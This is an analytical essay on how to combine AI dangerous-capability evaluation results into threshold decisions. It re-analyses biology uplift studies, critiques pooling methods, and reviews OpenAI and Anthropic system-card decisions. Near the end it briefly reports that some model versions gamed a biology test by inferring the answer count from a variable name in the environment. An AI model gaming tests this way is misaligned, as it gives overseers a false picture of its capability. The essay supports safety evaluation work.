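The pooled analysis used four Bayesian models of success and failure. Two describe only the number of successes per task and group. The other two describe each person's results and include a term for that person's skill. In each pair, one model estimates every task separately and the other uses partial pooling.

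The team compared the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores how well a model predicts each result from all the others. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Treatment of tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| With participant skill | Partially pooled | −309.0 |
| With participant skill | Separate | −310.8 |
| Without participant skill | Partially pooled | −362.7 |
| Without participant skill | Separate | −364.9 |

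They chose the model in the top row. The comparison gives a strong reason to include participants' skill, which improves the score by about 54 points. It gives very little reason to prefer partial pooling to separate estimates, since the gap there is about 2 points and each score has a standard error of about 16. (The standard error of the gap itself would be smaller, but the paper doesn't report it.)

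This kind of cross-validation also tests the wrong thing for a threshold decision. It measures how well a model predicts a known participant's result on a known task, but an evaluator wants to know about tasks outside the trial. Testing that would mean leaving out each task in turn and predicting it from the other four, which would give only five tests.

The chosen model's estimate of 1.42 is for a new task and new participants, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. For completing all three core tasks, the model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although fewer people had completed all three with AI than without. A model that builds up the workflow from its tasks will tend to find a benefit here, because the observed ratios for the three tasks multiply to 1.62 and the nine completions of the full workflow are too few to contradict it.

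### Pooling the published ratios

The same five ratios can illustrate the older methods. The calculation uses the natural logarithm of each ratio. The standard error of each logarithm is the width of the ratio's interval on the log scale divided by 3.92.

Cochran's Q is 2.90. It would average 4 if the tasks didn't differ, so the DerSimonian-Laird, Paule-Mandel and REML estimates of τ are all zero. The pooled risk ratio is 1.11, with these 95% intervals:

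- normal: 0.98 to 1.27
- Hartung-Knapp: 0.95 to 1.31
- modified Hartung-Knapp: 0.92 to 1.35

The Hartung-Knapp interval is narrower than the modified one because the rescaling factor q is 2.90/4, or about 0.72. All three intervals include 1 and seem to exclude more than a modest benefit.

Micropipetting gets 64% of the weight and cell culture gets 27%, which leaves 9% for the three harder tasks. Micropipetting was a preliminary exercise outside the core workflow, and most people passed it with or without AI. Excluding it raises the pooled ratio to 1.23 and gives a modified interval of 0.86 to 1.77.

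This is the problem of one task being far more precise than the others, but here the cause isn't extra runs. Every task had the same 153 participants. The logarithm of a success rate is simply much easier to estimate when success is common. On other scales the weights change completely:

| | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Difference in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled result | 1.11 | 1.40 | +4.3 points |
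| Normal interval | 0.98 to 1.27 | 0.97 to 2.03 | −0.9 to 9.6 |
| Hartung-Knapp | 0.95 to 1.31 | 0.94 to 2.09 | −2.0 to 10.7 |
| Modified Hartung-Knapp | 0.92 to 1.35 | 0.83 to 2.37 | −3.1 to 11.8 |
| Weight of micropipetting | 64% | 22% | 17% |
| Weight of RNA quantification | 2% | 10% | 31% |

The odds ratios here come from counts that reproduce the published rates. The odds of success are p/(1−p), where p is the success rate, and an odds ratio divides the odds with AI by the odds without it. Pooling risk ratios gives the most weight to the task with the most successes, and pooling differences gives the most weight to the one with the fewest, regardless of how much either task matters to the threat.

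The estimate of τ is zero on all three scales, but that is weak evidence that AI helps equally with every task. For the risk ratios, a 95% interval for τ runs from zero to about 0.65. If τ were 0.2, micropipetting's weight would fall to 40% and the pooled ratio would be 1.15. At 0.65, the weights would be nearly equal and the ratio would be about 1.20.

### Why 1.11 and 1.42 differ

The choice of scale explains part of the gap. The Bayesian model works with log-odds, then converts its predictions to risk ratios. In micropipetting, 78% of people succeeded without AI, so even a perfect success rate with AI would give a risk ratio of only 1.29, while the odds ratio has no upper limit. The pooled odds ratio of 1.40 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.07 for micropipetting but 1.37 for RNA quantification, and the average risk ratio over the five tasks is 1.24.

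Task weighting is another way to explain much the same part of the gap. If every task counts equally, the five observed ratios have a geometric mean of 1.22, with an ordinary t interval of 0.88 to 1.69. So an analysis in which micropipetting doesn't dominate gives an estimate between 1.2 and 1.25, even without a Bayesian model.

The rest of the gap is harder to explain. The 1.42 is the mean of a skewed distribution, but the skew seems to account for only a few hundredths. The figure also depends on the predicted difficulty of new tasks, since the same odds ratio gives a larger risk ratio on a harder task. The priors, which the paper calls weakly informative without giving their scales, may also contribute. The code is public, so anyone can rerun it to separate these influences.

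The intervals also differ because the one around 1.11 is for the average over tasks, while the one around 1.42 is for a new task, like a prediction interval. Hong and colleagues also use the upper end of the second interval as a limit on average uplift, which is cautious because prediction intervals are wider than intervals for an average.

As a limit for new tasks, 2.62 is less secure, because it depends on how much the effect of AI varies between tasks (τ). The 2009 prediction formula gives a range of 0.90 to 1.39 with τ at its estimate of zero, 0.53 to 2.50 with τ at 0.2, and 0.12 to 12 with τ at 0.65. Five noisy ratios aren't enough to distinguish these cases, so the prior for τ must have considerably influenced the upper limit in the Bayesian analysis.

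### The same people did every task

The intervals in the re-analysis have another fault, which none of the corrections in earlier sections can fix. They assume that the errors in the five ratios are independent, but the same 153 people attempted all five tasks. If chance put more capable people in the AI group, all five ratios would be too high.

There is good evidence that some people were much more likely than others to succeed. Nine people completed all three core tasks. If success on one task had been unrelated to success on another, the expected number based on the published rates would have been between two and three. It rises to about four after allowing for the rule that participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production.

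For k equally precise estimates with a correlation of ρ between any two, the true variance of their mean is

1 + (k − 1)ρ

times the variance from the usual formula. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and at virus production. If that value applied to every pair of tasks, the normal interval for the pooled odds ratio would widen from 0.97–2.03 to 0.78–2.53. For the risk ratio, where one task has most of the weight, it would widen only to 0.93–1.34.

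The Hartung-Knapp method measures uncertainty by the scatter between tasks. An error that all the tasks share adds no scatter and makes the scores look more alike. If the tasks didn't differ and the correlation were 0.40, Q for the risk ratios would average about 3.1 instead of 4. The usual estimators would still subtract 4 from Q, so they would tend to underestimate τ.

The best argument for the model that Hong and colleagues chose is that its term for participants' skill accounts for much of the dependence between task results, which pooling five published ratios cannot do. The same issue arises in any trial where one group of people works through several tasks, so reports of such trials should include either the individual results or the correlations between tasks.

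The trial's design also makes it harder to compare tasks, because participants chose how to divide their time and the team released some tasks weeks after others. Hong and colleagues warn that they can't separate these influences from the effect of AI on a single task. The low ratio for cloning, for instance, could partly reflect what people in the AI group chose to work on.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

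Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They used eight benchmarks, and all the work took place on a computer. The study had 57 participants in two groups with different designs:

- Ten people, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI.
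- Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on the two coding benchmarks. Most did a single task, either with AI or without it.

The six written benchmarks supplied 206 of the study's 210 questions and tasks, so most of the evidence comes from ten people.

AI improved scores on seven of the eight benchmarks, but by very different amounts. The table shows some of the results, including the smallest and largest differences. The last row is one of three tasks in a benchmark called ABC-Bench.

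| Test | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | 17.5 |

Which task shows the largest effect depends on the scale here too. The Virology Capabilities Test has the largest ratio, while the Fragment task has the largest odds ratio and the largest difference. Both groups scored zero on another ABC-Bench task, so its difference is zero and its ratio is undefined.

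The Fragment result also comes from very few people. The study lists 15 participants for each coding task, and the scores are consistent with 7 of 9 succeeding with AI and 1 of 6 without it. If those counts are right, a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 17.5 runs from about 1.2 to 250.

The reversal on Long-Form Virology was slight and not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues explain it by noting that all participants in that benchmark were given the key scientific paper, so people without AI didn't have to search for it. This explanation is plausible, and it means the eight benchmarks aren't exchangeable, because an analyst who knew that participants had the paper would have expected a smaller effect on that benchmark.

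### Why 4.16 does not mean "4.16 times more accurate"

Zhang and colleagues don't say in the paper how they calculated the 4.16. They call its interval, 2.63 to 6.87, an odds-ratio interval, and say AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% "after adjusting for variability". An appendix describes their statistical models in detail, but only for features of the participants' written responses, such as length and expressed confidence.

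The numbers themselves show that 4.16 must be an odds ratio. Going from 5% to a little over 17% multiplies accuracy by about 3.5. The odds go from 0.053 to about 0.21, which is roughly a fourfold increase. If p₀ is the accuracy without AI and OR is the odds ratio, the ratio of the two accuracies is

OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR)

The two ratios are close when success is rare and move apart as it becomes common.

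| Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI if the odds ratio is 4.16 | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 32% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 58% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |
| 78% | 94% | 1.2 |

So "4.16 times more accurate" overstates the result slightly when starting accuracy is 5% and badly when it is 50%, since accuracy that starts at 50% can at most double.

The adjusted starting point of 5% is rather low. It matches the score without AI on the Virology Capabilities Test, but scores without AI on the other tests in the earlier table were 10%, 17% and 58%. A logistic model with random effects for questions would produce this pattern because it describes the median question, not the average one. If Zhang and colleagues used such a model, the adjusted figures of 5% and 17% are not average scores.

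### Whether the interval allows for the choice of benchmarks

Since the method is unknown, it is unclear whether the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 applies only to these eight benchmarks or to the wider set of tasks they represent. A rough check is possible because three of the benchmarks have known odds ratios of 0.8, 6.1 and 7.1. If the other five all had the average log-odds ratio of these three, which would make the spread as small as possible, an equally weighted Hartung-Knapp interval centred on 4.16 would run from about 2.4 to 7.1.

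The published interval is narrower than that, even though the other five benchmarks surely don't all have the same effect. The check is crude, partly because Long-Form Virology awards partial credit, so its score isn't a simple success rate. Still, it suggests the interval omits at least some of the uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. For a single new benchmark, the same favourable assumptions give a range of about 0.8 to 21.

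Even so, AI clearly helped the participants a great deal on most of these tests. It is uncertain how far the figure of 4.16 applies to anything else.

### Using the two figures to judge a threshold

Comparing the studies requires a common scale. As odds ratios, the pooled results are 1.40 for the Active Site trial and 4.16 for the Scale AI and SecureBio study. The Active Site interval stays below 2.63, the lower end of the other study's interval, even with the modified Hartung-Knapp method or a correlation of 0.40 between tasks. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone.

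Pooling the two studies would be a mistake. The average odds ratio would be 2.4, and a Hartung-Knapp interval with equal weights would run from about 0.002 to 2,400. The average would also combine laboratory work with exam questions, and it's hard to think of a decision that depends on such an average.

For a threshold about novices making weapons, the laboratory result is closer to the ability in question. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair reading of an interval whose upper end is 2.62, provided the threshold concerns large effects and the five tasks represent the rest. The result doesn't show that AI gave no help.

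The computer-based result shows that AI can supply much of the knowledge that novices lack. With AI, they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could spend up to an hour and a half on many of the same tests. And with accuracy of around 17% on a typical question, an attacker who must get many answers right in a row would still be unlikely to succeed. A ratio alone doesn't show how low the accuracy is, because a rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold.

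The choice between ratios and differences can also change a conclusion. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. For completing the workflow, the Active Site interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which excludes 15. The interval for the ratio describes the same outcome and the same nine people, but it reaches 2.62, which sounds much more worrying. For cell culture alone, the interval for the difference reaches 28 points, so an evaluator who thinks cell culture is the bottleneck can't exclude a 15-point effect.

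The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but a threshold decision needs some such link between a pooled ratio and the harm.

Both studies may understate what AI could do for a more skilled user. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have changed the result.

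*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with AI during the Active Site trial. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Hong and colleagues had also noticed incorrect advice in molecular cloning, the one task where the AI group did worse. In the re-analysis, models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. This is a reason to expect larger effects now, perhaps most of all in cloning, and intervals calculated from the 2025 data don't account for the improvement.

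The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which several new AI models came out. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another AI model to a trial is fairly cheap. Repeating the trial with the same five tasks would show how much newer models help with those tasks, but it would leave about as much uncertainty as before about the other steps an attacker might need help with.

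## From a combined result to a threshold decision: rules in use since 2023

Even with an estimate and its interval, someone has to decide which results count as crossing a capability threshold, how much certainty to require, and what to do when tasks give conflicting results. Developers set cutoffs for individual tests in advance but leave most of the other choices to expert judgement. In the 2026 decisions described below, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported a random-effects estimate across its dangerous capability tests.

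### Pre-set bars and expert judgement

Anthropic introduced its policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original version paired capability levels with required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Such a commitment requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a model has reached each level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has since put less emphasis on that answer and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an Anthropic system card (a safety report that accompanies a new model).

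OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a procedure with four steps:

1. OpenAI fixes an "indicative threshold", or bar, for each automated test in advance.
2. It runs the tests on a new model and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders.
3. The group concludes that the model has crossed the capability threshold, concludes that it hasn't, or asks for deeper tests such as expert red-teaming.
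4. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

The procedure doesn't state how many tests a model has to pass. If a model passes none, the group may conclude that it is below the threshold. In every case the group uses "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, including how sound the tests are.

### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four tests for the High level in biology, which covers helping novices make known threats. OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that refuses to answer would otherwise look less capable than it is.

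| Test | Questions | Score | Score with refusals as successes | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra passed three of the four tests with the adjustment for refusals and two without it. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High. OpenAI also thinks two of the three passed tests may be too easy for current models and is considering retiring them, which would leave one pass and one failure. The result of a rule that counts passes therefore depends heavily on which tests are in the set.

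A pooled analysis of these scores would have been inconclusive. In log-odds, Astra's adjusted scores differ from their bars by 1.34, −0.35, 0.81 and 1.11. The average is 0.73, and a t interval that weights the tests equally runs from −0.46 to 1.92. Without the adjustment, the average is 0.04 and the interval runs from −1.34 to 1.43. Both intervals include zero, so neither supports a rule-out, and the analysis would have led to the same precaution.

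The bars are uncertain too. Three of them are estimates of the 80th-percentile expert score, and the one for unpublished protocols is based on only 12 experts. If those 12 were a random sample, there would be a 7% chance that all of them scored below the true 80th percentile, which would make the bar too low. The intervals in earlier sections don't account for this uncertainty.

OpenAI used four other tests for the Critical level in biology. The table gives the better result where OpenAI tested both Astra and a version that doesn't refuse.

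| Test | Measure | Result | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of virus shells | Rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | R² | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of bacterial viruses | Prediction error (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four bars, and OpenAI concluded that it was not at the Critical level. OpenAI calls its bars for the last three tests preliminary and says they were difficult to set, even after a survey of 14 outside experts.

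OpenAI made the cybersecurity decision on a different basis, relying partly on expert-led trials against real software. Astra would be Critical if it met either of two conditions. According to the system card, Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI had kept the earlier GPT-5.6 models below Critical because they couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help.

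Not all the evidence agreed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An average over both sets of tests would be hard to interpret, because one verified break-in shows that a model can break in, however many times it fails elsewhere. But the first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise from two targets.

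### Anthropic's decisions on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model also reports a bar for each automated test. In the tests on known biological weapons, Mythos 5.1 passed two long virology tasks, scoring 0.81 and 0.87 against a bar of 0.80, and a virology question set, scoring 0.58 against a bar of 0.221. It failed a test of evading DNA order screening because it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and the lower bar required all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed this threshold, so it kept the matching safeguards.

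Two automated tests covered novel weapons. In one, on designing and modelling RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, the lower of two bars. In the other, it was better than a standard protein model at predicting which virus shells would assemble. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. It regards the automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient", and it gave more weight to experts who found the model weak at original ideas and strategic judgement.

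The expert evidence also has a small-sample problem. Biologists gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift. Of three chemists, two gave it a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it a 0. A t interval for the average chemist's rating would be wider than the scale. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. But even if one chemist in ten would give a 4, a panel of three would include no such chemist 73% of the time.

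Other evidence pointed towards greater capability. In a planning exercise with five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, graders couldn't reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of the plant disease specialists. The system card doesn't say how much weight Anthropic gave this result relative to the experts' criticisms.

Anthropic combines general benchmarks into a single capability index, which put Mythos 5.1 at 162 (95% interval: 158 to 169). It used the index to judge whether AI progress was speeding up, which is relevant to a separate threshold for automated research.

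### Error rates when any task or every task counts

Suppose any one of five independent tasks can trigger an alarm, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

This is close to a worst case. The false-alarm rate is 5% on a task where the model is exactly at the bar, and much lower on tasks where it is far below. The total rate also falls, towards 5%, if errors on different tasks tend to occur together.

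The usual correction for testing several tasks requires stronger evidence on each one, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% instead of 5%. This makes real dangers harder to detect. Suppose the model's true success rate on one task is 70%, the threshold is 50%, and the standard error is 0.4 in log-odds. An uncorrected test then detects that the model exceeds the threshold 68% of the time, and a corrected test does so 42% of the time. An evaluator who worries more about wrongly ruling out a danger than about false alarms may reasonably skip the correction.

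A rule-out based on every task needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The evaluator computes a one-sided 95% upper bound for each task, which is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and declares the model safe only if all the bounds are below the bar. Suppose the model is actually at or above the bar on task D. A false rule-out requires D's bound to fall below the bar, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other tasks' bounds to fall below the bar as well can only lower that probability. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

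The disadvantage is a loss of statistical power. If the true success rate is 25% on every task, with standard errors of 0.4, the evaluator has an 87% chance of showing that a single task is below the bar. The chance of showing this for all four tasks is 56%, and for ten it would be 24%. More attempts help here, unlike with the pooled mean, because the rule concerns only the tested tasks and the spread between them doesn't matter. About 1.8 times as many attempts would raise the chance for all four tasks from 56% to 92%.

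OpenAI's conclusion about the Critical level in biology resembles this rule, but comparing scores alone with the bars gives less protection against a false rule-out. A model exactly at the bar on one test would score below it about half the time. If it were far below the bar on all the other tests, the false-rule-out rate would be about 50%, compared with 5% when the evaluator uses upper bounds.

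### The rules applied to the four tasks

In the original example, the success rates are 5%, 11%, 25% and 52%, and the bar is 50%. All the bounds in the table are one-sided.

| Rule | Deciding figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any score reaches the bar | D's score is 52% | Alarm |
| Alarm if any task is shown to be above the bar | D's lower bound is 36% | No alarm |
| Safe if every task is shown to be below the bar | D's upper bound is 68% | Not ruled out |
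| Safe if the pooled mean is below the bar (normal bound) | Upper bound is 39% | Ruled out |
| Safe if the pooled mean is below the bar (Hartung-Knapp bound) | Upper bound is just over 50% | Not ruled out |
| Safe if any necessary step is shown to be below the bar | A's upper bound is 12% | Ruled out |

Task D justifies neither an alarm nor a rule-out, which is consistent because about 25 attempts can't show which side of the bar the model is on. The other disagreements come mainly from different assumptions about how an AI model could cause harm, and more attempts would not resolve them.

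The rule in the last row does need a correction, because an evaluator who can pick whichever of four steps looks safest has an 18.5% chance of a false rule-out if the model is exactly at the bar on all four. The 12% bound already includes this correction, using an error rate of 1.25% per task.

One-sided bounds suit rule-outs because only the upper end matters. They are also easier to satisfy, because a one-sided 95% bound is too low 5% of the time, while the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is too low 2.5% of the time. With the Hartung-Knapp bound, the example narrowly misses a rule-out at 95% confidence but achieves one at 94%, so an evaluator who chose the confidence level after seeing the result could get either answer.

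### Matching the rule to the route to harm

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a structure that covers most cases. A threat usually has several routes, each with its own minimum requirements. A model poses the risk if it meets every requirement of at least one route. An evaluator would therefore apply an all-tasks rule within each route and an any-task rule across routes.

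The structure matters enormously. Suppose the model makes one attempt at each of the four tasks and the attempts are independent:

| Structure | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Any of the four tasks is enough | 70% |
| Either A and C together, or B and D together | 7% |
| All four tasks are necessary | 0.07% |

When the tasks represent alternative routes to the same harm, the combined result should reflect the task the model does best. When they represent steps in a chain, it should reflect the weakest step or the chance of completing every step, counting only steps that the attacker can't manage in another way. For example, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams that lack one of a few world-leading specialists. Such teams could do much of the work themselves, so a model's weakness at that work would be little reassurance.

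Retries can also invalidate a rule-out based on the weakest step. If an attacker can tell when a step has failed and can attempt each step up to ten times, the chance of completing all four steps rises from 0.07% to about 26%. That assumes attempts are independent, but a model may fail at a task in the same way every time. A bar of 50% on a single attempt would be too high for an attacker who can retry easily.

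The pooled mean suits a broad skill that people use across many kinds of work, where strength on one task can offset weakness on another. For example, OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement compares a model's effect with giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The tasks have to resemble the mix of real work, and a Hartung-Knapp bound accounts for having sampled only a few of them.

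Irregular also suggests giving a suite of tests a single score, the difficulty level at which the success rate falls to a chosen cut-off, such as 10%. This requires an agreed order of difficulty. Bova and colleagues similarly assume that tests lie on a single scale of severity. A laboratory procedure and a hacking exercise have no obvious order on either scale, so these approaches suit similar tasks better than a mixture.

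### Weights from a threat model

Inverse-variance weights don't reflect how much each task contributes to the danger. In the version of the example with many more runs of A and B, the Paule-Mandel method gives those two tasks 59% of the weight and D only 21%, mostly because A and B took fewer resources to repeat.

A threat model can supply different weights. Suppose specialists attribute 60% of the danger to task D, 20% to C and 10% each to A and B. The weighted average is then

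Σvᵢyᵢ, with standard error √(Σvᵢ²sᵢ²)

where vᵢ is the weight of task i and the weights add up to 1. The result is −0.66, a success rate of 34%, about twice the 16% that the Paule-Mandel weights give. With equal standard errors of 0.4, its upper bound is 44%, which would support a rule-out for these tasks. With the unequal runs, the upper bound is 54%, because the evaluator made only six attempts at the most important task. If attempts cost the same on every task, about half of them should go to D.

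This standard error applies only to the tested tasks. If those tasks are a sample from a larger population, the weighted estimate is about as uncertain as one from 2.4 equally weighted tasks, so threat-model weights make the shortage of tasks worse. Weighting also lets a high score on one task offset a low score on another, which is wrong when the tasks are steps in a chain.

Specialists may find exact weights hard to defend. An evaluator can instead work out how large a weight would change the decision. If the standard errors are equal and A, B and C share the remaining weight equally, the rule-out fails once D has more than about 72% of the weight. Specialists then need to agree only on whether D accounts for more than that share of the danger.

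### The costs of the two errors

A 95% confidence level is a convention, and the two possible errors rarely cost the same. If P is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and a false rule-out is R times as costly as a false alarm, the expected cost is lower if the evaluator treats the model as having crossed whenever

P > 1/(1 + R)

The cut-off is 5% if R is 19 and 1% if R is 99. In the earlier Bayesian analysis, the probability that the pooled mean was above the bar was 0.3%, 1.8% or 4.3%, depending on the prior. All three are low enough for a rule-out at the 5% cut-off, but only the 0.3% from the narrowest prior is low enough at the 1% cut-off. If the capability tested by task D were enough on its own to cause the harm, the probability based on that task's data alone would be about 60%. That would be high enough for an alarm unless a false alarm were at least 1.5 times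 as bad as a false rule-out.

P must come from a Bayesian analysis or an explicit judgement, because a p-value is not the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. The costs are also hard to estimate. The formula is mainly useful for showing what a decision implies. An evaluator who accepts a 5% chance that a model could help cause mass deaths should be prepared to defend a cost ratio of 19.

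A developer can apply some safeguards without applying the full set. While OpenAI still couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, added monitoring and continued testing, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Temporary measures like these are less burdensome than a full set of safeguards, so a lower probability that the model has reached the threshold can justify them. Anthropic similarly restricted access to some advanced biology in Mythos 5.1, even though it decided that the model was below the novel-weapons threshold.

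A rule should therefore have a third possible result, for cases where the evidence neither shows that a model has crossed the threshold nor rules it out. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. A third result could let such a caveat trigger more tests or temporary safeguards, whereas it has no effect under a rule with only two results.

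### A margin below the threshold

A margin guards against errors that statistical intervals don't capture, such as weak elicitation, and allows for improvements between tests. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed deployment under existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, relied on early-warning tests. Passing one meant that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

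Suppose the evaluator in the example thinks better prompting and tools could raise every score by half a unit of log-odds. To allow for this, the evaluator lowers the bar from 50% to 38%. The normal bound for the pooled mean is 39%, which is now too high to support a rule-out. Task C can't be ruled out either, because its upper bound is also 39%. The weakest-step rule still gives a rule-out, since task A's bound is 12%.

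Counting refusals as successes works like a margin, because it assumes that the model could have answered every question it refused. On Astra's tacit knowledge test, this added 27 percentage points and turned a failure into a pass. A margin chosen after the results are known can also decide the outcome, so the evaluator should set its size beforehand.

### Fixing the rule before the results

OpenAI's bars for automated tests are a limited form of advance commitment. A bar on each test doesn't determine what follows from three passes and one failure. The company also introduced three new tests for the Critical level in biology in the same system card that reported Astra's results on them, and it expects to change the bars for those tests as it learns more. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons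 since its previous report.

Such changes can be improvements. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test environment. Keeping a flawed test for consistency would be a mistake. But readers can't tell a repair from a convenient revision unless they see the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change. One remedy is to report the decision under each rule for the first model affected.

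On the four tasks, an evaluator could get a rule-out by choosing the pooled mean with a normal bound, or an alarm by choosing the highest score, and either choice would look like standard practice. Evaluators should therefore record the target quantity, the weights, the bars and margins, the type of bound and the confidence level before testing. They should also record what they will do if a task turns out to be broken or too easy.

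### Whether to combine unlike tasks at all

There are strong reasons not to pool some sets of tests. OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level in biology use a rank correlation, an R², a composite score and a prediction error. There is no natural way to convert a distance from the bar in one of these units into another. Even with a common scale, the average may not correspond to anything an attacker could do. A single combined number can also distract readers from the one task that matters.

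Critics can add that experts use information a formula leaves out. In one of Astra's cybersecurity tests, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. The attempt was scored as a full success, but OpenAI's staff recognised possible contamination and built a newer test. A random-effects model would have included the score as if it were valid.

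Experts who reach a single verdict also combine the tests, using weights nobody can see. When Anthropic ruled out the novel-weapons threshold despite two automated results above their lower bars, it gave more weight to the expert reviews. That may well have been right, since the automated tests cover only narrow parts of the work. But outsiders can't tell what result on those tests, if any, would have changed the decision, or whether Anthropic would weigh the same evidence the same way for its next model.

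This is a good argument for stating the weights and the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule should be an average. For tests with no common scale, an evaluator can state which combinations of passes and failures count as crossing the threshold, and report each task's result with its own bound. Experts can then judge whether each test is valid and whether there is reason to depart from the rule. If wrongly ruling out a crossing is the worse error, a departure that weakens safeguards should need a stronger written justification than one that tightens them.
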